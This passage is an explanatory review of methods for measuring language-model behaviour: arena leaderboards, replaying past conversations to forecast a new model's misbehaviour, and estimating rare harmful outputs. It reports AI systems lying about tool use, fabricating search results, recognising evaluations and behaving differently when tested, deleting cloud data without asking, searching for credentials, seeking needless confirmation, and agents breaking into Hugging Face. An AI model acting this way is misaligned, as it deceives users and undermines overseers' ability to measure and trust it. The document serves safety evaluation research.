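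Another disagreement, over open models' share of the arena's data, comes mostly from counting different models. Arena criticised a figure of 8.8% and gave its own as 40.9%. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models, whose share Singh and colleagues put at 8.9%. They estimate another 29.7% for models whose weights are public but whose training data or code may not be, for a total of 38.6%.

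Singh and colleagues' criticism of how the site retired models is more serious. They found that the site had nearly stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model's score reflects the prompts that people sent while it was active. In a simulation with four models and a changing mix of tasks, retiring one model halfway through also changed the ranking of the other three, because its old results still affected their scores.

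### Later changes to the arena

Arena now publishes a list of retired models. It also changed how it presents scores from private tests. The company, then called LMArena, had planned to mark a model's score as provisional until it received 2,000 new votes if the developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 2025 any model tested anonymously before release gets a "preliminary" label until it has enough new votes.

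This largely deals with lucky scores, if readers take the label seriously. But Arena still lets companies test several versions and see the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish every score and to limit each company to perhaps three versions at a time. Without the unpublished scores, outsiders can't tell how many versions a company tried. Willison had criticised Arena's first response for ignoring this problem, because a company can still release whichever version scored highest when only the released model's score is published.

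In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from sessions in which users chat directly with a model. It had been turning 10% of these sessions into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. Their prompts were longer and harder, with more coding, so the change altered the population that the scores describe. Arena also found that models did better when the same company's model had written the earlier replies. Choosing the new models at random did not randomize the earlier conversation, a problem that Jin and Syrgkanis avoid by assuming a single reply. Arena added a term to its statistical model to correct for the same-company advantage, and another for voters' tendency to favour the answer on the left.

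A newer leaderboard, Agent Arena, randomly assigns one model to each entire session. Arena launched it in June 2026 for multi-step work, such as building software, and recorded about 160,000 tasks in one week. It measures each session through signals such as approval clicks, praise and complaints, and failed commands, instead of asking users to compare two answers. It estimates how much each model improves these signals relative to the average model.

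Even this design had selection bias in some of its scores. "Steerability" originally measured how often a model fixed a mistake after a user's correction, so it covered only turns that followed a mistake. Suppose that, over 1,000 turns each, one model makes 50 mistakes and fixes 60% of them, while another makes 200 and fixes 80%. The second model gets the higher score, although it leaves 40 mistakes unfixed and the first leaves 20. In September, Arena began judging every turn it could assess. In October, it made a similar change to its measure of failed commands, which had covered only sessions where something went wrong.

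## Replaying past conversations to forecast a new model's failures

Arenas and randomised trials compare models that people can already use. Before a release, a company needs to forecast how often a new model will misbehave, but its logs come from older models. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation, in which the new model writes the next reply in conversations that users had with an earlier model, and the company counts how often that reply is bad. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). When the rate of bad replies changed a lot, the method usually predicted whether it would rise or fall. But its forecasts of GPT-5.4's rates were no better overall than assuming no change.

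### From an old conversation to a forecast

Suppose someone asked GPT-5.2 for a spreadsheet formula and then asked it to check the result online. The simulation picks one of the user's messages at random, say the second. It deletes everything after that message and keeps the rest, which Williams and colleagues call the prefix. GPT-5.4 then writes its own reply in a setting built to resemble ChatGPT.

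An automated audit searches the simulated replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking. The researchers add any it finds to their list, then finalize the instructions that an AI grader will use for each kind. The forecast is the share of simulated replies that the grader flags. After the release, they run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

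Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, with GPT-5 Thinking as the grader. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material. Most of the other nine are forms of deception, such as inventing the result of a web search.

Because the same grader produces both the forecast and the later measurement, comparing them can't reveal the grader's mistakes. If it misses half of all lies, a forecast of 10 lies per 100,000 replies could match the measured rate while the true rate is 20. For many kinds of deception, the grader also relies on the reasoning the model writes before answering, so it could miss deception by a model that writes down less of its reasoning.

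The simulation replaces only one reply, so it can't show how the user and the new model would influence each other over several turns. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating more turns didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts. They also sample messages instead of people, so a user who sends 100 messages counts 100 times as much as one who sends a single message. This works for estimating the rate of misbehaviour per reply, but not for estimating how many users encounter it.

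### Conversations that the simulation leaves out

The data cover August 2025 to March 2026, with about 200,000 conversations each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. The conversations come only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues also excluded Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, any conversation with an attached file, and all conversations from ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

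Some of these exclusions probably matter for estimating hazard. People may choose Temporary Chats for subjects they want to keep private, much office work involves attached files, and Codex can change files rather than only describe the change. The check after release used the same kind of filtered traffic, so it can only show whether the forecast was accurate for that traffic. If models invented facts twice as often when summarising attached files, neither the forecast nor the check would show it.

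### Predicting rises and falls

Williams and colleagues predict whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more common by comparing its simulated rates for the old and new models. They compare these predictions with those from Challenging Prompts, a collection of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, which OpenAI already used in its safety reviews. The collection covers nine kinds of disallowed content, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases.

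| Actual change in the rate | Simulation right | Challenging Prompts right |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| Less than 1.5-fold | 8 of 14 (57%) | 9 of 14 (64%) |
| All comparisons | 20 of 27 (74%) | 16 of 27 (59%) |

Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including those that Challenging Prompts doesn't cover, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes of at least 1.5-fold.

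Three of the six large changes that Challenging Prompts got wrong concerned extremism. The prompts drew no extremist content from any model, so they predicted no change, which counted as an error. This is a real weakness of a small set of prompts. Excluding extremism, though, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases, only two more than Challenging Prompts.

The 92% also covers only rates that turned out to change by at least 1.5-fold, and nobody knows before a release which rates those will be. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how often a forecast of a large change comes true. In the rounded figures published for these nine kinds of content, the simulation made 12 forecasts of a change of at least 1.5-fold. The direction was right in 10, but the rate changed by at least 1.5-fold in the predicted direction in only 7. For GPT-5.2, the simulation suggested that unsafe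 replies about self-harm would fall from 7.3 to 1.3 per 100,000, but the real rate stayed at about 5.

### Predicting how often misbehaviour occurs

OpenAI's announcement of the method, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of 1.5-fold. If a behavior occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7 times in 100,000. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale, across 60 forecasts for three models.

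These figures are less impressive than they seem, because common kinds of misbehaviour tend to stay common from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for simply reusing GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is about 1.5-fold either way. The two methods do differ a lot on particular kinds of misbehaviour, as these rates per 100,000 replies show:

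| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple, which a company would want to know before release. It also forecast that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose.

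In the main statistical test, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how improbable it made the numbers they later observed. The simulation scored better than reusing the old rates for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The test therefore gives no evidence of an overall gain, but it could easily miss a modest one because a few common kinds dominate the average.

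Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better than a forecast of no change on 8 of the 11 rates that changed by at least 1.5-fold, but on only 3 of the 9 others. Splitting the rates this way partly produces that result, because a forecast of no change is always wrong by at least 1.5-fold on the first group and by less than that on the second.

OpenAI's announcement describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered, meaning that the researchers filed them before seeing the results. They filed a first set on March 6, before GPT-5.4 came out. They then improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on April 20, after the release. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. They later found two mistakes in the figures used for comparison, and correcting them made the simulation look worse.

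| Version of the analysis | p-value against unchanged rates | p-value against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of March 6, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of April 20, before seeing outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final version, after corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

So the only forecasts made before the release did not significantly beat either alternative. Williams and colleagues disclose all this in an appendix. They warn against treating the final 0.047 as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

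### Environment error and prefix error

The largest miss was calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. It occurred 21 times as often as forecast. A forecast can miss like this because the simulated setting differs from the real product, or because users have different conversations with the new model.

Williams and colleagues separated these causes with an extra simulation, in which GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from its own users after the release. Let r(5.4→5.2) be the rate of misbehaviour when GPT-5.4 answers prefixes from GPT-5.2's users, r(5.4→5.4) the rate when it answers prefixes from its own users, and r(5.4) its actual rate in ChatGPT. Then

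r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

The left side is the total error of the forecast. The first bracket is the prefix error, since the model and the simulated setting are the same and only the conversations differ. The second is the environment error, since the conversations come from the same users and only the setting differs. The two errors can cancel, so if old prefixes halve the rate and the simulated setting doubles it, the forecast will be exactly right by luck.

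Environment error caused most of the largest misses. Without it, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating the replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a problem they have since fixed. Preparing the data can also cause errors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with that model in April, warns that removing identifying details from conversations may make the grader see fabricated facts where there are none. The report also calls the simulation "still experimental".

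Prefix error is the part that measures selection, because it is the change in the forecast when the conversations come from the new model's own users. But it reflects more than those users' choices. Prefixes also contain the old model's earlier replies, and the GPT-5.2 conversations ended on January 31, almost six weeks before the GPT-5.4 ones began, so news, seasons and product changes could all have altered the traffic. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, rates varied more while a single model was in use than between successive models, though updates to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain some of that variation. Because rates vary over time, Williams and colleagues suggest using only the most recent conversations.

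The largest prefix error was 2.5-fold, which suggests that people used GPT-5.4 much as they had used GPT-5.2. But the researchers measured GPT-5.4's traffic only in the second and third weeks after release, and people may take longer to discover what a new model can do.

### When a new ability attracts new tasks

Replay tests the new model on tasks that the old model's users thought worth bringing to the old model. In the earlier example of 1,000 tasks, the first model failed on 15% of the 520 tasks in its log. If the company replayed that log with the better model, it would expect 432 successes on the 480 easy tasks and 20 on the 40 hard ones, a failure rate of 13%.

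After the release, users bring 240 hard tasks instead of 40, and the better model fails on 168 of 720 tasks, or 23%. The replay predicted a small fall in the failure rate, but the rate rose by more than half. Because the simulated setting was perfect in this example, all of the forecast's error is prefix error.

The replay still correctly showed that the new model does better on the old tasks. Because both models answer the same prefixes, users' choice of model can't confound the comparison. But it is a mistake to treat the comparison as a forecast of what will happen once people can choose their tasks again.

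A company could reduce the error if it knew how use would change. Counting each of the 40 hard tasks six times gives the correct forecast of 23%. This works only if the old log includes the kinds of requests the new model will receive. If the new model is the first that can manage a customer's bank account, the old log may contain no such requests, in which case replay can't estimate how often the model would move money without permission. Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't show how well the method works when what models can do changes suddenly.

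The company could instead let a small random group of users try the new model first and take prefixes from their conversations. OpenAI has done something similar with its own staff. To simulate coding work for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, it mixed prefixes from the previous model with prefixes from an unfinished version of the new one. Staff who try unfinished models probably differ from customers, but at least some had begun to adapt their work to the new model.

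### Simulating tools for coding agents

Replay is harder when a model acts as an agent. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls to run tests, edit files or query servers, and each result depends on the state of systems outside the conversation. Letting an unreleased model use the real systems could cause the damage the company is trying to forecast.

OpenAI therefore has another language model simulate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 sessions of OpenAI employees using Codex, all of which had the complete state of the code available. The simulator can consult the original session, run commands in a copy of the code as it was at the time, and look up how tools responded in other sessions. It also has read-only access to some network services.

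In a test of realism, GPT-5.4 was shown a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked to pick the real one. It would choose a perfect simulation 50% of the time. It chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra resources, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of them.

This shows that GPT-5.4 couldn't tell the two apart, but a better judge might. Later simulations did somewhat worse on similar tests. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reports that a newer judge picked the simulated session 42% of the time. The original session is also a good guide to what a tool would return if the new model takes similar steps, but a much less useful one if a more capable model tries something different, which is when realism matters most.

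OpenAI's simulation suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously harmful actions, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking, more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring of employees' sessions found an increase of similar size. For ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI couldn't fairly compare its forecasts with what happened because it had changed the simulation so much since the GPT-5.5 report. Being able to check forecasts later is one of the method's main attractions, so a company needs to keep a working copy of the old version of its simulation.

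OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) applies the method to 54,218 coding tasks. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's replies for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's, a fall of 53%. With so few flags, the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 30 to 70% because of chance alone. Not every kind of misbehaviour became rarer, since Astra searched for login credentials more often than Sol did.

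OpenAI warns that results from its employees' work don't directly measure safety for outside customers. The results may not cover other work inside the company either. Difficult hacking problems in a test were central to the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A replay of ordinary coding work probably wouldn't include such problems.

### Whether models recognise the simulation as a test

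A model that realises it is being tested may behave better than it would with real users. Williams and colleagues therefore gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It classified 98.9 to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as evaluations, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI reports a figure of 5.1% for simulated conversations.

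The traditional tests included competition mathematics and standard coding problems, which are easy to recognise from clues in their format, such as a request to save the answer in solution.py. Most of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for evaluations seemed to involve schoolwork or people trying out the model. OpenAI notes that many of its traditional evaluations already use real conversations and avoid this problem, so the near-100% figure doesn't apply to them.

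A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works. Williams and colleagues searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment evaluation, and found them in 1.2 to 26.8% of replies in traditional alignment tests and 0.018% of replies in real use. They also looked for any reasoning about how the model was being graded or monitored, which appeared in 62 to 76% of replies in the alignment tests and 0.12% in real use. On all three measures, the simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one.

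The newer coding simulations were less convincing. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. These figures are based on what the models wrote in their reasoning, so they aren't comparable with the 5.38% from a model that was asked to classify transcripts. The original sessions also came from several models, so the gap may reflect differences between models as well as the simulation's realism.

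OpenAI checked whether this awareness explained Astra's better behaviour by dropping every task where either model had mentioned a test. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. We can also make a rough estimate by assuming that Astra behaved perfectly whenever it mentioned a test, and that it would otherwise have misbehaved on those tasks as often as on the rest. Without the awareness, it would then have had about 38 flags instead of 34, still far below Sol's 73.

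This would understate the effect if Astra was most suspicious of the tasks most likely to provoke misbehavior. Both checks also miss suspicions that Astra didn't write down. The AI publication Transformer points out that Astra puts less of its reasoning into words than earlier models did, so its true rate of awareness may be higher than measured.

### WildChat as a substitute for private logs

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested whether they could use WildChat instead. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write a new final reply to 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in ChatGPT. The WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less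 in a given way, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

This is a fairly good result for conversations held with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) also reports that about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and that 3% consisted only of a greeting. Old prompts can still reveal faults that nobody had seen when the data were collected. For example, WildChat prompts produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one.

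WildChat worked much less well for agent-related behaviour, such as lying about tools or claiming to work in the background. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors for six such kinds of misbehaviour were about 37 times as large as for the others. A few very large misses probably account for that average, because their average error for all eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, including these six, was only 3.6-fold. Still, larger errors for these six make sense, since WildChat's users had a chatbot and no agent to give tasks to. This is also the clearest evidence in OpenAI's work of what happens when replayed conversations predate an ability.

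Outside researchers usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that hiding it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty. The grader needs the reasoning to detect concealed uncertainty because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

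WildChat also lets researchers compare models from companies that won't share their logs. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. For 11 of the models, they could compare the resulting ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

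This close agreement is surprising, because ordinary chats contain few of the situations that Petri creates. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may mostly detect common faults, such as making things up or complying too readily. Newer models also tended to do better on both, which would produce similar rankings even if the methods measured different things. Because the judge was an OpenAI model, it may have favoured replies that follow OpenAI's policies. Replacing it with OpenAI's older o3 hardly changed the ranking, but a judge from another company would be a better check.

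## Estimating how often rare harmful behaviour occurs

Replaying ordinary traffic works for failures that happen at least a few times in 100,000 replies, but some harms matter even when they are much rarer. Williams and colleagues estimated that they could expect to detect a new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 only if its rate was at least about 0.003%, or 3 in 100,000. ChatGPT received 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, and at that volume a failure with this rate would happen about 540,000 times a week.

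To estimate lower rates, researchers either extrapolate from the riskiest queries they have or deliberately induce bad behaviour and adjust the estimate to account for this. Both approaches can greatly reduce the number of samples needed, but the estimate still depends on which queries the researchers start with.

### What a clean log proves

Suppose a company checks n independent, representative conversations and finds no harmful ones. If harm occurs at rate p, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

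(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

A million clean conversations therefore give an upper bound of 3 in a million, which still allows up to 3,000 harmful conversations in a billion. The bound is weaker if the conversations are not independent. If the million came from 50,000 people, and harm depended almost entirely on who the user was, the bound would be closer to 3 in 50,000.

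Selection can cause larger errors. Suppose that 1 conversation in 100,000 involves a dangerous context, such as a user in a severe mental health crisis, and that the model misbehaves in 10% of these conversations and never in others. The true rate is 1 in a million, or 1,000 in a billion. The table shows what a log of a million conversations would contain.

| How the company collects and checks the log | Expected harmful cases found | Chance of finding none | Correct upper bound if it finds none |
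|---|---|---|---|
| Representative sample, perfect detector | 1 | 37% | 3 in a million |
| Dangerous contexts at a tenth of their true share | 0.1 | 90% | 30 in a million |
| The same, with a detector that misses half | 0.05 | 95% | 60 in a million |

An analyst who didn't know about the missing contexts or the weak detector would report an upper bound of 3 in a million in all three cases. Here the true rate happens to be lower. But if the model misbehaved in every dangerous context, the true rate would be 10 in a million, and a log with a tenth of those contexts would still be clean 37% of the time. The analyst would then report an upper bound less than a third of the true rate. If the log left out dangerous contexts altogether, no number of clean conversations would show how often the model misbehaves in them.

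A company that can recognise dangerous contexts can bound the rate of harmful behaviour with fewer conversations by testing the model in those contexts directly. Thirty clean replies in such contexts put the failure rate there below about 10%. If 1 conversation in 100,000 involves a dangerous context, and the model is safe elsewhere, the overall rate is then below 1 in a million. Getting the same bound from ordinary traffic would take 3 million clean conversations. But the company would need to know how common dangerous contexts are, and if it estimates this from a log that underrepresents them, its bound will be too low.

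### Rare replies and rare queries

Harm can be rare because of the model's randomness or because of the queries. A model picks its words partly at random, so the same query may get thousands of refusals and then a harmful answer. Alternatively, a query that nearly always gets a harmful answer may be one that people seldom send. If p(x) is the chance that a reply to query x is harmful, the overall rate is

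rate = E[p(x)], averaged over the queries people send

A harmful reply rate of 1 in 10,000 could mean that every query has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful reply, or that one query in 10,000 always gets one. Sending a single query 10,000 times would have a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful reply in the first case, but would almost certainly produce none in the second.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) studies rare replies by estimating how often a small model trained on children's stories continues a fixed story opening with text that is very hard to read. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies rare queries, using models that always choose the most likely next token (a word or part of a word) so that only the input varies. It estimates probabilities between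 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the term "elicitation probability" for p(x), the chance that a query x gets a harmful answer. This probability is more informative than a single reply, because two queries that are both refused may have very different chances of getting a harmful answer next time. They estimate p(x) for a few hundred queries and use those estimates to forecast how high it will be for the riskiest of many thousands.

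They first convert each probability to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, predicts that, far enough into the tail of many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in their evaluation set and extend it to higher scores.

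In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a 1 in a million chance of a harmful reply, or 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance, or 10⁻⁴. If the exponent keeps shrinking by a third, the riskiest of 10,000 queries will have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 60. A company could make this forecast before seeing any harmful replies. But the forecast is sensitive to small errors. If the riskiest of the 1,000 queries really had a 1 in 3,000 chance, the forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 would be about 1 in 15.

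For their main tests, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast results for larger sets, and compared their method with one that assumes the scores follow a normal distribution. The table gives the average error, measured on a logarithmic scale and then converted to a factor.

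| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value method | Normal-curve method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | about 50-fold | about 250-fold |
| Share of queries above a set risk | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply, from 1,000 queries | about 20-fold | about 320-fold |

The 50-fold average error partly reflects a few very large misses. Forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the alternative, and low forecasts create false confidence. The method's forecasts can help a company decide where to look harder, but they aren't precise enough to show that a risk is below a strict limit.

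Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because a single run of the model is enough to calculate it. Real harmful answers vary in wording. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries and looked for key terms. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the riskiest query would elicit those terms more than half the time.

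They also tested whether instructions that set up a model for a particular job, such as giving health advice, led it to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. When no instructions in the evaluation set had led to such an answer, the extreme-value method's forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.14 on average, only slightly better than the simpler method's 0.18.

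The larger sets had at most 500,000 queries, while popular chatbots receive billions. Jones and colleagues expect that reaching that scale requires only slightly more extrapolation on their logarithmic plot. That would be reasonable if the most dangerous queries were more extreme versions of the risky ones already in the evaluation set, but they may be a different kind of query. In the earlier example, where 1 conversation in 100,000 is a dangerous context, a set of 1,000 has a 1% chance of including one. The ten highest scores would almost always come from ordinary conversations, and a line fitted to them would give no information about the dangerous ones.

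### Producing harmful replies on purpose

Estimating a small p(x) by repeated sampling is expensive. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost with importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of a model by shifting its internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers. They sample k replies from this version and weight each harmful one by its probability under the original model, P(y), divided by its probability under the version they sampled from, Q(y):

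estimate = (1/k) × Σ h(y) × P(y) / Q(y)

Here h(y) is 1 if a judge model labels reply y harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 tries, and the unsafe version gives the same kinds of harmful reply half the time. Each harmful reply gets a weight of 0.0002. About 250 of 500 samples will be harmful, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500, which is 1 in 10,000. If the researchers had sampled 500 replies from the original model instead, they would have had only a 5% chance of seeing a harmful one.

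Angell and colleagues applied this to 313 harmful requests and five open models. None of the requests contained a jailbreak, which is wording designed to defeat a model's safeguards. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

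Grading errors could account for part of this rise. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000, it would flag at least one reply for 63% of requests even if the model never misbehaved. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes, and importance sampling doesn't remove these errors.

Their estimates from 1,000 weighted samples generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary ones, and they report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall. The comparison leaves out requests for which none of the 10,000 ordinary replies was harmful, so it can't confirm estimates far below 1 in 10,000. Some published estimates are much lower, including one of 5 in a trillion.

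The saving was less clear when Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) reran the method to compare it with their own in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. Each method could use 1,024 samples per run, and the errors below are for averages over five runs on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Type of request | Harm rate in 10,000 ordinary replies | Error of Angell and colleagues' method | Error of Liu and colleagues' method |
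|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.6% | 31% | 14% |
| Hate or harassment | 3.8% | 44% | 16% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 129% | 26% |

These results show that a tenfold saving isn't guaranteed, though the test isn't decisive. The first two rates are so high that 1,024 ordinary replies would contain about 27 and 39 harmful ones, which leaves little for importance sampling to improve. The third rate is estimated from about 25 harmful replies, so it is uncertain by about 20%.

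Liu and colleagues use only the original model, not the unsafe version. The model writes many replies in parallel, and at intervals their program copies the unfinished replies that seem most likely to turn harmful and drops some of the others. It divides the weights among the copies so that the estimate stays correct on average. For a small story-writing model that produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 tries, the best version of this method was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. A version guided only by a toxicity score was less than half as efficient.

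The main advantage of Liu and colleagues' method is its greater accuracy when the definition of harm changes. They lowered the threshold for calling a story toxic, which raised the true rate from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. When they reused samples drawn for the narrower definition, Angell and colleagues' method gave 12.1 in 100,000, less than half the true rate. Every tabulated version of Liu and colleagues' method was within 15% of the true rate.

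Importance sampling went wrong here because the unsafe model mostly produced the original kind of failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) argues more generally that a good sampler must cover the different ways a failure can happen, as well as make failures frequent. Suppose half of a model's harmful replies are plain instructions and half are hidden in fiction. If the unsafe version almost always gives plain instructions, the estimate will usually be about half the true rate, and the samples will contain no evidence of the missing half.

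For the same reason, finding no failures with importance sampling doesn't justify a rule-of-three bound, since the failures may be among outputs that the altered model rarely produces. Parulekar and Liu describe this problem in searches over inputs, which often find no query that triggers the rarest outputs and therefore return an estimate of exactly zero.

### Working towards rare prompts in stages

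In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how rare a behaviour is over a distribution of prompts, without access to the model's internals. They define this distribution with a fixed formula that turns 200 random numbers into 40 tokens from a language model's vocabulary, which need not be that of the model they test. They then approach the rare event in stages, using a form of sequential sampling that engineers call subset simulation.

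To study excessively long replies, they send 1,000 prompts and keep the 100 that produce the longest ones. They make small random changes to those prompts until they have 900 more whose replies are at least as long as the shortest of the 100, and then repeat the process. Each completed stage narrows the search to the most extreme 10% of the previous set, so the estimate is

probability = 0.1^(completed stages) × share of the final set that reaches the target

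For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the target was a reply of at least 20,000 tokens. The cut-off rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then 8,118, and about a third of the final set reached 20,000. The estimate is therefore 0.1³ × 0.335, or about 3.4 in 10,000. Producing this estimate took 3,700 prompts, and ordinary sampling with the same number would have produced about one such reply.

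Eshra and colleagues compared their method with ordinary sampling in four cases. In each case, the average of five runs of their method fell within the 95% interval from ordinary sampling. They don't claim the same accuracy for much rarer events. They also studied only overlong and repetitive replies, which waste computing power but are mostly harmless to users.

The rate of overlong replies depended heavily on how the prompts were built. Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B produced an overlong reply 54.5% of the time with prompts built from its own vocabulary, but only 0.93% of the time with prompts built from a small Qwen model's. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the prompts sent to Claude, which suggests that those prompts bore little resemblance to normal requests. Eshra and colleagues say that their figures are for comparing models under the same conditions and don't estimate how often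 people encounter the behaviour.

In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) study how often a model will violate its safety policy if a given fraction of users are trying to break the rules, which is closer to the question a company would ask. They calculate that estimating the rate of a 1 in 100,000 event to within about 10% takes around 10 million ordinary samples, but only about 100,000 with subset simulation, which estimates a small probability in stages. They choose the stages by how close each conversation is to known jailbreaks, as measured from the internal activity of Llama Guard, a model that judges whether text is safe.

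The researchers' estimates differed from reference values by 2.6% on average when at least one user in 1,000 was hostile. But the reference values were uncertain by about 28% either way, so the method's true error could be much larger than 2.6%. The method did about as well on a second style of attack after the researchers recalibrated it with labelled examples, which a company wouldn't have for an attack nobody has seen.

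The method also assumes, rather than estimates, the share of messages that come from hostile users, and better sampling of attacks can't show whether that share is right. If 5% of hostile users' messages succeed and these users send 1 in 1,000 of all messages, the overall rate is 50 per million. If they send 1 in 10,000, it is 5 per million.

Researchers also have to decide whether overestimates or underestimates are worse. Parulekar and Liu tested estimators on small models. Their own method usually did better when both kinds of error were penalised about equally, but an older method, which tends to overestimate, did better when underestimates were penalised much more. They suggest that an audit for catastrophic risks might reasonably prefer the older method, while a team that can't tolerate many false alarms might not.

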